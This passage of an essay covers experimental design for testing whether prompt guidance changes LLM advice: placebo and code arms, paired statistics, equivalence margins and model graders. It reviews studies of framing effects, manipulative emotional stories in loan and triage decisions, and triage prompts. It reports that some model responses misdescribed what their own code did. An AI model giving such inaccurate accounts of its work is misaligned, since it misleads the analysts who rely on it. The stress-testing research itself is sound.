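| Guidance | The model answers with the rule in its prompt |
| Code | A program applies the rule to the facts of the case and sets the advice |

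Comparing guidance with no guidance gives the total effect of adding the rule. Comparing irrelevant text with no guidance gives the effect of a longer prompt, and comparing guidance with irrelevant text gives the effect of the rule's content. Comparing guidance with code shows what the operator gains or loses by having a language model apply the rule.

The experiment has six steps:

1. The operator writes the guidance with the help of some development cases, then stops changing it.
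2. Before seeing any results, the operator records the outcomes, the cost of each kind of error, the smallest difference that matters and the number of scenarios.
3. Physicians agree on the right advice for a new set of scenarios. Each has an original message, several equivalent rewordings and a positive control, in which a changed fact calls for different advice.
4. Every arm receives every version of every scenario several times, in mixed order, on the same model version and settings.
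5. Graders score the replies without knowing which arm produced them.
6. The operator compares the arms scenario by scenario.

The mixed order protects the comparison from changes in computing conditions. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) found that the same unmodified model gave results up to about 3 percentage points apart on different server instances. An operator who tested one arm per day could mistake such a gap for an effect of the guidance.

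The test should use the same temperature as the service. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering it just to reduce noise. If a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across true/false questions, a temperature of 0 turns every chance into 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions.

### Why irrelevant text needs its own arm

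Text can change a model's performance even when its content contributes nothing. In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) gave small code-writing models information about the errors in their failed programs and let them try again. On 40 hard combinations of model and task, the models passed the public tests in 10 cases with the real error information and in 12 with a placebo that kept the form of the message but removed the relevant content. İşcan had decided in advance that the error information would count as useful only if it beat both the placebo and a baseline without it.

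The choice of placebo determines what the comparison can rule out. *The Quine Test* (2026) used 529 words about ocean currents as a system prompt, which controls for length. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a reminder meant to reduce bias with one of similar length that asked only for a clear, properly formatted choice and a brief explanation. This second placebo also controls for the effect of receiving any instruction. If the breathing rule did better than the ocean currents but no better than "read the message carefully", its medical content would not explain the improvement.

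A placebo can also do harm. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), models were less accurate after reading a long set of proposed solutions than when solving the problem afresh. Replacing the proposed solutions with solutions to unrelated problems caused much of the same loss, and 104 of the 192 wrong answers matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems. Guidance that beats a harmful placebo may still be no better than an empty prompt, so the operator needs to compare it with both.

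### What the code arm adds

If code outperforms the guided model, the rule is sound but the model applies it unreliably, and the operator could move the rule into software. If both make the same errors, the rule needs revision. If the guided model does better, it is probably handling cases the rule does not cover. Code needs structured facts, so someone or something must first extract them from the patient's message. Running the program once on physician-checked facts and once on model-extracted facts separates errors in reading the message from errors in the rule.

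*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) came close to the full design. It tested whether emotional stories sway eight models in loan decisions, grade appeals and emergency triage. In one scenario, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672 and the rules require 680, so the right decision is to refuse. One version added a story of hardship, and another added a passage of similar length on a neutral topic such as a botanical garden. A positive control raised the score to 700, which should lead to approval. The researchers ran each version 20 times.

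Emotional stories lowered the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points compared with neutral text. The models gave the right decision in 82.2% of the positive controls, so they were not simply rigid. Most failures came from two grade-appeal scenarios, which had pass rates of 44.1% and 55.3%.

Chun and Elkins did not include a test arm in which code made the decisions, although fixed rules determine the correct answers to their cases. A short program would decide every loan case correctly if it had the right figures. For the grade appeals, someone would first have to decide whether a document counts as evidence, and the models may have had difficulty with that step.

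### Choosing the outcomes before the test

The main outcome should be harm-weighted error, which counts each mistake according to its cost:

*harm-weighted error = (C × missed emergencies + needless referrals) ÷ patients*,

where *C* is the number of needless referrals considered as bad as one missed emergency. The flip rate comes next, followed by abstention, the share of cases in which the assistant withholds a recommendation. Abstention needs separate attention because an assistant that never gives advice makes no errors in this formula. The last outcome is usefulness, such as the share of patients who receive correct advice specific enough to act on.

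An operator who chooses the main outcome after seeing the results can almost always find something that improved. Even if the guidance had no effect, four independent tests at the usual 5% significance level would produce at least one apparent effect about 19% of the time.

Here are invented results for 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have an emergency.

| | No guidance | Irrelevant text | Guidance | Code |
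|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 20% | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Missed emergencies | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Needless referrals | 90 | 92 | 180 | 110 |
| Total harm if *C* = 10 | 190 | 192 | 230 | 160 |
| Total harm if *C* = 30 | 390 | 392 | 330 | 260 |

Unlike the irrelevant text, the guidance halves the flip rate. But it also adds 90 needless referrals while preventing five missed emergencies, so it reduces total harm only if a missed emergency is more than 18 times as bad as a needless referral. The flip rate may be lower only because of the extra referrals.

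The code arm misses as few emergencies as the guided model and makes 70 fewer needless referrals, so it is the better choice at any value of *C*. The guided model seems to be applying the rule to patients the rule was not meant for.

### Comparing the same patients in both arms

Every arm uses the same patients, so the operator can compare the advice patient by patient. Suppose the guided model catches seven of the ten emergencies that the unguided model missed, but misses two that the unguided model caught. The other 91 emergencies have the same result in both arms, so they provide no evidence about which arm is better.

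McNemar's test uses only the patients whose result changed. If the guidance made no difference, changes for the better and for the worse would be equally likely, like heads and tails. With *b* changes in one direction and *c* in the other, the test calculates

*(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)*.

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For small numbers, calculating the coin-toss probability directly is better. A split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur by chance 18% of the time, so the reduction in missed emergencies could easily be luck. If the guidance adds 100 needless referrals and removes 10, the formula gives 90² ÷ 110, or about 74, which chance cannot plausibly explain. The experiment would then have shown that the guidance increases needless referrals, but not that it reduces missed emergencies.

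The 95% confidence interval for the change in missed emergencies runs from 10.8 fewer to 0.8 more per 100. If the guidance led to 10.8 fewer, it would be worthwhile as long as a missed emergency were at least about eight times as bad as a needless referral. If it led to 0.8 more, it would not be worthwhile however bad a missed emergency was.

Pairing makes the estimate more precise when both arms tend to find the same cases hard. By Miller's formula, if the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference. Miller also gives a formula for the number of independent cases needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *δ* at the 5% level, it is approximately

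*n = 7.85 × (variance of the paired difference) ÷ δ²*.

In the triage example, the variance is 0.0875 and *δ* is 0.05, so the test needs about 275 emergencies instead of 100. If only one patient in ten has an emergency, the operator would need about 2,750 randomly chosen patients to get that many, so it is more practical to include extra emergencies in the test and adjust the totals afterwards.

### Why repeated runs are not independent evidence

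Ten runs of 240 scenarios produce 2,400 answers, but they are not equivalent to answers about 2,400 patients. If a scenario is hard, the model is likely to fail it repeatedly. The effective sample size is the number of independent answers that would give the same precision:

*effective sample = N × m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)*,

where *N* is the number of scenarios, *m* is the number of runs of each, and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same scenario. With a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample is 2,400 ÷ 5.5, or about 436.

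| Runs per scenario | Answers | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 240 |
| 2 | 480 | 320 |
| 5 | 1,200 | 400 |
| 10 | 2,400 | 436 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 480 |

Treating the 2,400 answers as independent would give a confidence interval less than half as wide as it should be. Repeats are still needed to measure the noise floor, but after a few runs, adding scenarios provides much more information than adding repeats.

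The same problem arises when several questions share a source. Miller analysed results on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found that the standard error was three times as large when he accounted for the shared passages.

A simple solution is to resample by scenario. A computer draws 240 scenarios at random from the original 240, allowing repeats, and keeps all the rewordings, runs and arms for each one drawn. It calculates the difference between the arms, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. Zhang and colleagues resampled their 240 scenarios 5,000 times. Their interval for the share of advice that changed between gain and loss wordings was 30.5% to 34.4%.

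Operators can check the whole procedure by running the same arm twice and comparing the results. Kaplan tested 40 model configurations twice each. On one set of questions, the 95% interval for the difference between the two samples excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, which is the 5% expected by chance. A much higher share would have meant that the intervals were too narrow. This check is useful because two evaluations of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models, as *evalci* (2026) points out.

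Four arms also allow six pairwise comparisons, and testing each at the 0.05 level could produce at least one false positive up to 30% of the time. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 questions and concluded that claims about their ranking need both paired tests and a correction for multiple comparisons. The operator can reduce the risk by choosing in advance the two or three comparisons that matter, then applying Holm's method to them. This method compares the smallest of *k* p-values with 0.05 ÷ *k*, the next with 0.05 ÷ (*k* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

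### Failing to find a difference does not show equivalence

In the invented example, the operator could truthfully report that the guidance had no statistically significant effect on missed emergencies, even though the data are compatible with both a slight increase in them and their near elimination. A small enough test will miss almost any effect. İşcan says explicitly that a tie in a second experiment, where trained and untrained models had eight successes each, is not evidence that they perform equally well.

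To show equivalence, the operator needs an equivalence margin, the largest difference too small to matter. The test succeeds only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. Researchers usually choose a 90% interval because they run two separate tests at the 5% level, one for whether the difference is below the upper limit and one for whether it is above the lower limit.

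*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) shows how this leads to three possible verdicts. With no information cards, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option 62 percentage points less often under loss wording than under gain wording, and the verdict was "swayed". With three cards, the gap was 6 points and the verdict was "inconclusive". The verdict was "within threshold" only with four cards, when the gap was 4 points.

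Chun and Elkins set a margin of ±3 percentage points. Their main result passes because its 95% interval, from −1.7 to +1.4, lies within that margin. In an additional experiment on immigration decisions, the effect of emotional stories was +0.8 points, with an interval from +0.4 to +1.1. This effect is statistically detectable but within the margin.

Their claim about instructions is weaker. When they removed the instruction to ignore the story, its effect was +1.0 points, which they describe as well within the margin. But the interval runs from −2.5 to +4.6, so the result is inconclusive by the stricter standard. The main result also covers only nine scenarios, which leaves considerable doubt about new ones however many times the models answered. One model failed to return a valid answer in 24.6% of the neutral cases and 17.8% of the emotional ones. Unequal losses can create or hide a difference,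 so an operator should count missing answers as an outcome in each arm.

The margin must depend on how much harm an error would cause. Three percentage points may be tolerable for loan approvals, but in triage that margin would allow 30 more missed emergencies per 1,000. For missed emergencies, the operator mainly needs to show that the guidance increases the rate by no more than a very small amount.

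A finding of equivalence also holds only for the settings tested. Kaplan compared a model trained on mostly harmful medical advice with one trained on correct advice. On questions about self-interested behaviour, they differed by about 1 point with step-by-step reasoning switched on and by 30 points with it off.

### Tuning guidance on the test cases

If an operator rewrites the guidance each time it fails a test case, the final score measures how well the guidance fits those cases. The operator therefore has to keep development cases separate from test cases and put all rewordings of a scenario in the same group. Otherwise the test would include patients whose cases shaped the guidance. In a follow-up experiment with 40 scenarios, Zhang and colleagues used eight for development checks and kept 32 for the test.

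Selecting the most promising result has a similar effect. Kaplan first tried seven sets of questions and found a shift of about 18 points in one of them. He chose that topic for the main study but wrote new questions, and the shift fell to 12 points. He had expected some shrinkage, because a result selected for being large is likely to be partly luck. The same applies to an operator who tries 20 versions of an instruction and reports the best score.

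### Grading by another model

People cannot read tens of thousands of replies, so researchers often have a language model grade them. When Kaplan had his grader score 600 replies twice, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. In a sample of 60 replies, it agreed with two blind reviewers on 96% of the replies that took a clear position, although one reviewer was an AI assistant and the human reviewer labelled only 20.

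A grader can give repeatable results and still miss errors. When Kaplan gave it medical answers already known to be harmful, the grader labelled 77% of them as harmful. If it missed the same share in every arm, a true difference of 10 percentage points would appear as 7.7. The direction would be right, but the effect would look smaller than it was.

Kaplan argues that a grader's biases cancel out in a comparison as long as they stay the same. Guidance can break this condition by changing the style of the replies. For example, an instruction to be cautious may add phrases such as "seek help if you are worried", and a grader may give credit for these even when the recommendation is wrong. Clinicians should therefore check a sample of replies from every arm. Grading the replies again with a model from another developer can show whether the result depends on the grader, as it did in one clinical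 study described below in the section on instructions to admit uncertainty.

### Finding which part of the guidance did the work

A long system prompt may improve decisions because of one sentence, while other sentences have no effect or make decisions worse. In *Do Your Guardrails Even Guard?*, Das Antar, Huan and Banovic developed a method for estimating how much each instruction contributes. They used GPT-4o to judge whether a résumé was of high or low quality and to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. Each task had seven instructions, which they call guardrails.

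Seven instructions can be switched on or off in 128 combinations. Testing all of them on 4,870 résumés would have taken 623,360 queries, so the researchers ran 102,400 and trained a small neural network to predict the rest. They then estimated the probability of using each instruction, starting at about one half. The probability rises if using the instruction brings the mix of "high" and "low" answers closer to the mix in the experts' labels.

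The method favoured an instruction based on evidence about good résumés (0.64) over a deliberately misleading one that stated the opposite (0.36). Two instructions based on expert opinion seemed useful when tested together, but redundant once the evidence-based instruction was included. In the reoffending task, instructions to ignore names, gender and ethnicity did not improve agreement with the recorded outcomes, and sometimes did worse than no instructions. This result doesn't settle whether a court should use them, since their purpose is to prevent discrimination.

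The study found modest overall gains in F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives found.

| Use of instructions | Résumés | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Best fixed combination | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Random selection for each case, using the estimated probabilities | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The highest scores came from choosing instructions at random for each case. This is a poor fit for a system that should be consistent, because two identical résumés could receive different guidance. The estimates for single instructions are also uncertain, with widely overlapping 94% intervals of 0.25 to 1 for the evidence-based instruction and 0 to 0.76 for its opposite. Because the method compares the overall mix of answers, errors in opposite directions can cancel out, as they do in net drift. The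 study had no arm that received irrelevant text. Its published procedure also estimates the probabilities and scores the results on the same dataset.

Tang, Pitis and McIlraith, in *Optimizing a Margin of Safety via Prompt Repair for Large Language Models*, examined individual passages more directly. Their leave-one-out test removes one passage from the full prompt, and their add-one-in test adds one passage to a minimal prompt. After each change, they calculate how much more probable the model finds a prepared safe reply than a prepared unsafe one:

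*margin = log p(safe reply) − log p(unsafe reply)*,

with each logarithm averaged over the tokens in the reply. In one case, a user asks for the last four digits of a client's social security number. Removing a passage that expressed urgency raised the margin most, while removing a passage that protected personal information lowered it.

Testing a passage within the full prompt and testing it on its own can give different results. For example, a passage about conflicting instructions was mildly protective in the full prompt but harmful on its own. If two sentences give the same rule, removing one may not change the results, even though removing both would. With only two or three passages, an operator can avoid these problems by testing every combination.

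Tang and colleagues call their experiments preliminary. They used a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and five safety cases with five new queries each. The margin increased in all five cases, but they repeated the whole editing procedure for each new query, so the results do not show that one fixed repair works on unseen queries. They also scored two prepared replies instead of the advice the model would write, and did not measure usefulness. For triage, leave-one-out and add-one-in could identify passages worth examining. The operator would then test those passages on actual recommendations, with harm-weighted error as the main outcome.

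## Instructions in the prompt compared with rewriting the input

If a chatbot's advice depends on how people describe the odds, its operator could instruct the model to ignore the wording, or use software to restate the odds in a standard form before they reach the model. Zhang and colleagues tried both remedies on the same cases.

### How gain and loss wording changed the advice

The researchers built 240 scenarios, divided equally among healthcare, finance, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. In each one, a person is considering a consequential action, such as starting a treatment or signing a settlement, and asks what to do. GPT-5 drafted 288 candidates, and the researchers selected and edited the final set. Each scenario has four versions, in which the action has a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of turning out well. Each version is worded in three ways, giving the chance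 of the good outcome (gain), the chance that it will not happen (loss), or the "estimated probability of a positive outcome" (neutral). This makes 2,880 prompts.

Seven models answered every prompt once at temperature 0. They had to recommend yes, no or uncertain, and rate the risk of the action from 1 to 5. A case is one scenario at one probability, put to one model. The table compares the answers to the gain and loss wordings in the 6,644 cases where the model gave valid answers to all three wordings.

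| Advice under gain wording | Advice under loss wording | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Same as under loss wording | Same as under gain wording | 4,491 |
| Uncertain | No | 1,301 |
| Yes | Uncertain | 681 |
| Other changes to or from "uncertain" | | 129 |
| Yes to no, or no to yes | | 42 |

The recommendation changed in 2,153 cases (32.4%) but reversed between yes and no in only 42 (0.63%), so a test that counted only reversals would have missed almost all of the effect.

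At least 92% of the changes made the advice less favourable to acting when the prompt used loss wording, and the models answered "no" at least 17 percentage points more often. The wording therefore produced a large net drift as well as a high flip rate. A person told "no" rather than "uncertain" is advised against acting instead of being left to decide.

Readers could also notice the difference in the models' explanations. Three people rated 140 pairs of responses on a five-point scale without knowing which wording had produced each one. On average, they rated the responses to loss wording as making the action sound riskier (3.51, against 3.24 for gain wording) and as guiding the user more firmly (3.55 against 3.23). The differences were modest, and the raters agreed with one another only moderately.

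The flip rate ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. The other six models averaged about 27%, so the effect doesn't depend on GPT-4o-mini. None of the seven belongs to the newest generation. Wording mattered more when success was unlikely, with a gap in the models' own risk ratings of 0.54 points at a 20% chance of success and 0.11 points at 80%.

### One scenario under each condition

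In one finance scenario, a person with $20,000 in savings is thinking of putting $8,000 into a friend's startup. At the 60% level, the neutral version gives a 60% estimated probability of a positive outcome. The gain version gives "a 60% chance that it will lead to a positive financial outcome", and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not.

The researchers tested the remedies on three of the models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6), using 32 scenarios held out from development. They first rewrote each scenario as a conversational message, to check that the effect did not come from their fixed templates. They ran every condition three times. The table shows the startup case under each condition, along with the results for all 32 scenarios.

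| Condition | What the model reads in the startup case | Pairs with different advice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | A 60% chance of success, or a 40% chance of no success | 36.8% |
| Conversational message | The same two statements in a more natural message | 34.2% |
| Conversational message with instruction | The same two messages, preceded by an instruction to disregard positive or negative phrasing | 22.8% |
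| Input rewriting | In both cases, a 60% probability of success and a 40% probability of no success | 6.7% |
| Identical conversational message, repeated | The same message each time | 7.1% |

The instruction reduced disagreement by 11.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 7.6 to 15.2. The noise floor was 7.1%, so wording accounted for about 27 points of the disagreement in conversational messages. The instruction removed roughly 42% of those 27 points, assuming repeated runs were about as noisy with the instruction as without it.

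The instruction's effect is harder to explain. It required the model to work out both probabilities, base its advice on them and on the facts, and state what was missing if it lacked necessary information. The last requirement could change how often a model answers "uncertain", regardless of any effect on framing. The study had no arm with irrelevant text or with only one part of the instruction, so any of these parts, or the longer prompt itself, may have contributed.

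The instruction may also have made reversals between yes and no more common. They rose from 0.52% to 1.56% of pairs, or from 6 to 18 out of 1,152. Zhang and colleagues do not treat this as a reliable increase, which is reasonable for such small counts from 32 scenarios. But a reversal is the most serious kind of flip, so an operator using a similar instruction should measure reversals separately.

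Results also varied between models, which the averages do not show. With conversational messages, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its advice in 14.1% of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 32.0% and GPT-4o-mini in 56.5%. In the main study, Gemini was more sensitive than Claude, at 32.6% against 22.8%. The two tests used different numbers of scenarios as well as different messages, so the reason for the reversal is unclear. An operator could not safely use either test alone to choose the more robust model.

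Zhang and colleagues cite DeFrame, an earlier method by Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) for reducing framing effects in language models, as part of the motivation for their two remedies.

### Why rewriting reached the noise floor

Rewriting turns the gain and loss versions into the same sentence, so comparing them amounts to comparing repeated runs of one input. Disagreement should therefore fall to the noise floor, and it did, with disagreement at 6.7% and the noise floor at 7.1%. This drop follows from the design and does not show that the models became better at reasoning about probability.

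Rewriting the input is still useful because the model never receives the original wording and so cannot be influenced by it. An instruction relies on the model to convert one description into the other and then disregard the original wording.

The harder step is to produce the standard sentence from what a person writes. In the experiment, each message had a slot for the statement of probability, so the researchers could fill it with the correct sentence. A patient might instead write that "about four in ten people don't get better on this drug". The software would have to find the figure, work out which outcome it refers to, calculate the other probability and leave the rest of the message unchanged. If the patient had mentioned a 40% chance of side effects, rewriting it as "a 60% chance of success" would be wrong. Every patient who used that phrase might then get the same wrong advice,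 and a consistency test would not detect it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had to replace faulty rewrites, which shows that this risk is realistic.

Rewriting can also remove relevant information. A person who chooses to mention the chance of failure may be signalling that they could not cope with it. In that case, more cautious advice would respond to their situation and not only to the framing. The two versions in the study give the same odds, but real people who choose different words may differ in other ways. It would be safer to keep the original message for other purposes, or to ask the person how much loss they could cope with.

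The standard form also influences which advice everyone receives. The study measured whether the two versions led to the same answer, but did not establish whether that answer was closer to the one for gain wording or loss wording. Stating the favourable probability first, as the researchers' sentence does, might itself affect the answer. An operator could test this by reversing the order.

### Consistent advice about an open question

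Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the advice was right, and for most of their scenarios no single right answer exists. The startup case shows why. Suppose a failed investment loses the whole $8,000. On average, the investor breaks even if a successful one earns a profit *G* such that

*0.6 × G = 0.4 × $8,000*,

which gives a profit of about $5,333. If the chance of success were 20%, the profit would have to be $32,000. The scenario does not say what success would pay. Nor does it say whether the investor could manage after losing 40% of their savings, which matters even if the average return is positive.

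"Uncertain" is therefore a defensible answer, and so is "no" if one thinks people should not risk so much of their savings. An operator repeating the experiment could use the four probability levels as a positive control, since models should recommend acting more often at 80% than at 20%. To measure the quality of the advice, the operator would also need to add the missing payoffs and preferences and have experts agree on the answers.

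### Emotional stories and fixed rules

Chun and Elkins used nine loan, grade-appeal and triage scenarios in which the rules determine the answer. For example, the triage rules prioritize patients whose blood oxygen is below 92% and exclude descriptions of distress that no objective finding supports. They compared neutral passages with emotional stories at three levels of intensity, written either eloquently or in short fragments. They tested eight models at a temperature of 0.7.

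The net drift of −0.1 percentage points was within the researchers' 3-point equivalence margin. The flip rate was also low, at 2.9% (194 of 6,734 matched pairs), with 88 changes towards approval and 106 away from it. The most intense stories did not produce a larger drift than the mildest ones. The main result is strong evidence that, in these nine cases, an emotional story does not systematically bias the models' decisions.

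The prompts in that experiment told the models to ignore the stories. Chun and Elkins varied the prompt in two further experiments to find out whether this instruction was responsible. A positive drift means the story increased approvals.

| Prompt | Net drift, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Story marked as inadmissible, with an instruction to ignore it | −0.4 | −4.1 to +3.4 |
| Story called "additional context", with an instruction to follow the facts and rules | −1.1 | −4.7 to +2.5 |
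| Story called "applicant statement", with no instruction about it | +1.0 | −2.5 to +4.6 |
| Rules against using such stories removed, story kept separate | −0.3 | −3.8 to +3.1 |
| Rules against using such stories removed, story placed among the case facts | +2.4 | −1.1 to +5.8 |

The researchers conclude that robustness does not depend on the instruction. But all five results, including the one without the instruction, are inconclusive by the main experiment's standard, because every interval extends beyond the 3-point margin.

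Drift was 1.4 points higher with no instruction than with the strictest one. If the two estimates are independent, the interval for that difference runs from about −4 to +7 points. The strictest instruction may therefore have had no effect, or it may have prevented a shift large enough to matter in lending or triage.

The no-instruction prompt still gave the models some guidance, because its rules described personal stories as inadmissible. The prompt in the last row comes closest to removing both cues, and it has the largest estimated drift, although the data are also compatible with no drift. Chun and Elkins are also inconsistent about which models they used to test the instruction. Their main text refers to all eight, while an appendix refers only to open-source models.

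A smaller problem is that one template for the neutral passages includes a reminder for the officer to judge the request strictly by the admissible information and the rules, which is closer to guidance than to irrelevant text. This does not explain the small drift, because if the reminder made decisions more accurate, it would have widened the gap between the neutral and emotional versions.

### Flip rates of 43% with almost no drift

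The researchers also ran a pilot with more forceful stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 27 stories that used stronger emotion, hints of supporting evidence, or appeals to authority and social pressure. Across eight models, the net drift was +0.6 points, with an interval from −3.6 to +4.8. Chun and Elkins interpret this as no meaningful shift in decisions. But the flip rate was 43.2%, about 15 times as high as in the main experiment. These figures imply that about 22% of pairs changed towards approval and about 21% away from it.

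One possible explanation is that the analysis paired answers from different cases. The correct decision is to approve, or to give priority, in three of the nine scenarios. A model that always followed the rules would therefore approve one third of the time. If someone paired each of its answers to an emotional version with a randomly chosen answer to a neutral version, the two would differ with probability

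*2 × ⅓ × ⅔ = 44.4%*.

That is very close to the reported rate, and it would occur even if no story had changed any decision.

The flips could also be real effects of the stories. The researchers checked whether each story pushed in an adversarial direction relative to the correct answer. If this means that some stories pushed for refusing qualified applicants, successful manipulation would change decisions in both directions, and net drift would understate its effect. But for the numbers to balance, the stories would have had to overturn about a third of the correct refusals and nearly two thirds of the correct approvals. Changes at such different rates would cancel almost exactly only by coincidence.

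A pairing error is therefore the more likely explanation, but this is an inference from the arithmetic. The accuracy for each case under each version would show whether the flip rate is an artefact, in which case accuracy would have stayed high, or whether the models were highly vulnerable to the stronger stories, in which case it would have fallen. Net drift alone cannot distinguish the two, so the pilot does not support the claim that decisions are robust to more forceful stories.

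### Instructions that supply a missing method

In the loan and triage cases, the rules specified how the models should decide. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* examines cases where the model has to choose the method. The researchers asked 11 models to write code for predicting risk in child welfare, healthcare and employment. They varied how much the prompt explained about the problem and collected 9,240 responses.

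The difficulty is that past decisions affected the recorded outcomes. Suppose a child-welfare hotline receives reports about a group of similar children. Without an investigation, 60% would be the subject of another report within six months. With an investigation and support, 20% would be. If the hotline investigated 80% of the cases, the recorded rate is

*0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28%*.

A model trained on all the records would estimate these children's risk at only 28%, because earlier help had worked. Staff might then decide not to investigate new cases like theirs, although the risk without an investigation is 60%.

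Let *X* be what the hotline knows about a child, *Y* the recorded outcome, and *Y*(0) the outcome if nobody investigates. *T* is 1 if the hotline investigated and 0 if it did not. The code should estimate E[*Y*(0) | *X*], the expected outcome without an investigation for children with the same known facts. Training on every record estimates E[*Y* | *X*] instead. The simplest solution is to train only on cases that were not investigated, because

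*E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]*.

This holds if, among children with the same known facts, the decision to investigate did not depend on any unrecorded sign of risk. There must also be uninvestigated cases for every kind of child whose risk the model will predict.

The next table gives the share of responses whose code used an acceptable method. Each cell lists the figures for child welfare, healthcare and employment, in that order.

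| What the prompt added | Six models tested in August 2026 | Five newer models tested in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0%, 0%, 20% | 23%, 2%, 78% |
| How the intervention affects outcomes, and how staff will use the predictions | 51%, 57%, 51% | 100%, 99%, 99% |
| The same, with a brief statement of what to predict | 56%, 67%, 79% | 99%, 99%, 100% |
| The same, with a fuller statement of what to predict | 68%, 72%, 78% | 100%, 99%, 100% |
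| What to predict in mathematical notation, and the main assumption | 93%, 96%, 99% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| The training procedure | 99%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| The notation, assumption and procedure | 99%, 100%, 99% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

The near-perfect results for the training procedure are unsurprising, because that prompt told the model to train on cases without the intervention and the scoring checked whether the code used a method of this kind. The score shows that the models followed a clear technical instruction, but it doesn't show that they understood the problem.

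The prompt that explained only the intervention and the purpose of the predictions is more informative, because it left the model to work out the method. With this prompt, the older models used the correct statistical procedure 51% to 57% of the time, up from 0% to 20%, and the newer models did so almost every time. The study didn't test the effect of adding irrelevant text, but a longer prompt alone is unlikely to lead a model to the correct procedure so often. This is good evidence that missing information about the task was a major cause of the errors.

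Responses with better-worded explanations did not always have better code. Without guidance, 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses acknowledged that past decisions had affected the outcomes but used code that did not correct for this effect. Of these 86 responses, 63 warned in the explanation that the code did not predict what would happen without intervention. An analyst who read only the code would have missed that warning.

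Partial guidance could make the older models' responses more misleading. Without guidance, 3.8% of them wrongly claimed to estimate the intended risk or described correct code inaccurately, compared with 8.1% with the three plain-language explanations. The explanations described the intended target, and some responses repeated that description although their code did something else. Among the newer models, misleading claims fell from 1.1% to 0.15%.

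Models that followed the correct procedure usually did not state its assumptions. When the prompt gave only the procedure, 2.4% of the older models' correct responses and 21.1% of the newer models' named an assumption that the procedure required. If hotline workers had investigated children partly because of warning signs missing from the records, the recommended code would still underestimate the risk. To notice the problem, the analyst would need to know that the procedure assumes the records include those signs.

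A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored the responses. Its judgments of whether the code was suitable matched an author's in 104 of 105 responses from the newer models. Nobody ran the code, so the results support conclusions about the choice of method, but not about whether the predictions would be accurate or would improve decisions. The employment data come from a study well known among statisticians, which may explain why models did best there without guidance.

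### Prompts modelled on human decision-making

Patients' messages are often incomplete, and a model giving health advice has to decide how to interpret them as well as how cautious to be. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) tested prompts based on naturalistic decision-making, the study of how people make decisions with limited information in real settings.

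The researchers wrote two prompts that tell the model how to reason about a case. The recognition-primed prompt tells it to compare the patient with familiar cases, recall the usual decision, imagine whether that decision would work, and change it if it would not. The data-frame prompt tells the model to form an interpretation of the case, look for facts that do not fit, and consider alternatives. The default prompt only describes three levels of urgency and tells the model to choose one.

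The researchers took 45 real messages from a website where people ask doctors questions. Two physicians agreed on the right level for each message. Ten ChatGPT models answered every message ten times under each prompt, which gave 13,500 answers.

| Correct answers | Default | Recognition-primed | Data-frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 45 cases | 63.3% | 67.6% | 66.7% |
| 2 emergencies | 100% | 98% | 99% |
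| 30 cases needing a doctor, but not urgently | 82.5% | 82.0% | 82.8% |
| 13 cases suitable for self-care | 13.4% | 29.8% | 24.6% |

The overall gain is statistically clear but small. Because 30 of the 45 patients needed a non-urgent appointment, an assistant that recommended one to everyone would score 66.7%. That matches the data-frame prompt's score and nearly matches the recognition-primed prompt's, but the assistant would miss both emergencies. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor basis for choosing between these prompts.

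Most of the improvement came from patients who could look after themselves. Some models that had rarely or never recommended self-care under the default prompt did so more often with the new prompts. Average accuracy for patients who needed non-urgent appointments hardly changed, but with the recognition-primed prompt it fell for 12 of those patients and rose for eight.

A prompt that makes a model more willing to recommend self-care can be dangerous if it also makes the model less cautious about emergencies. Compared with the default prompt, the recognition-primed prompt produced about 213 more correct self-care answers out of 1,300, but it also missed the emergency in four of 200 answers, while the default prompt missed none. If the prompt caused those four errors, it would reduce total harm only if a missed emergency were less than about 53 times as bad as an unnecessary doctor's appointment.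 This calculation ignores the 30 non-urgent cases. More importantly, all 200 emergency answers concerned the same two patients, which is too few to determine whether the prompt is safe for emergencies.

The results also differed between models. Accuracy for GPT-4.1 mini rose from 49.8% to 62.4% with the data-frame prompt. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, showed no clear gain from either prompt, whether or not it reasoned before answering. The guidance improved average accuracy, but Kopka and Feufel found that repeated answers varied by a similar amount under all three prompts.

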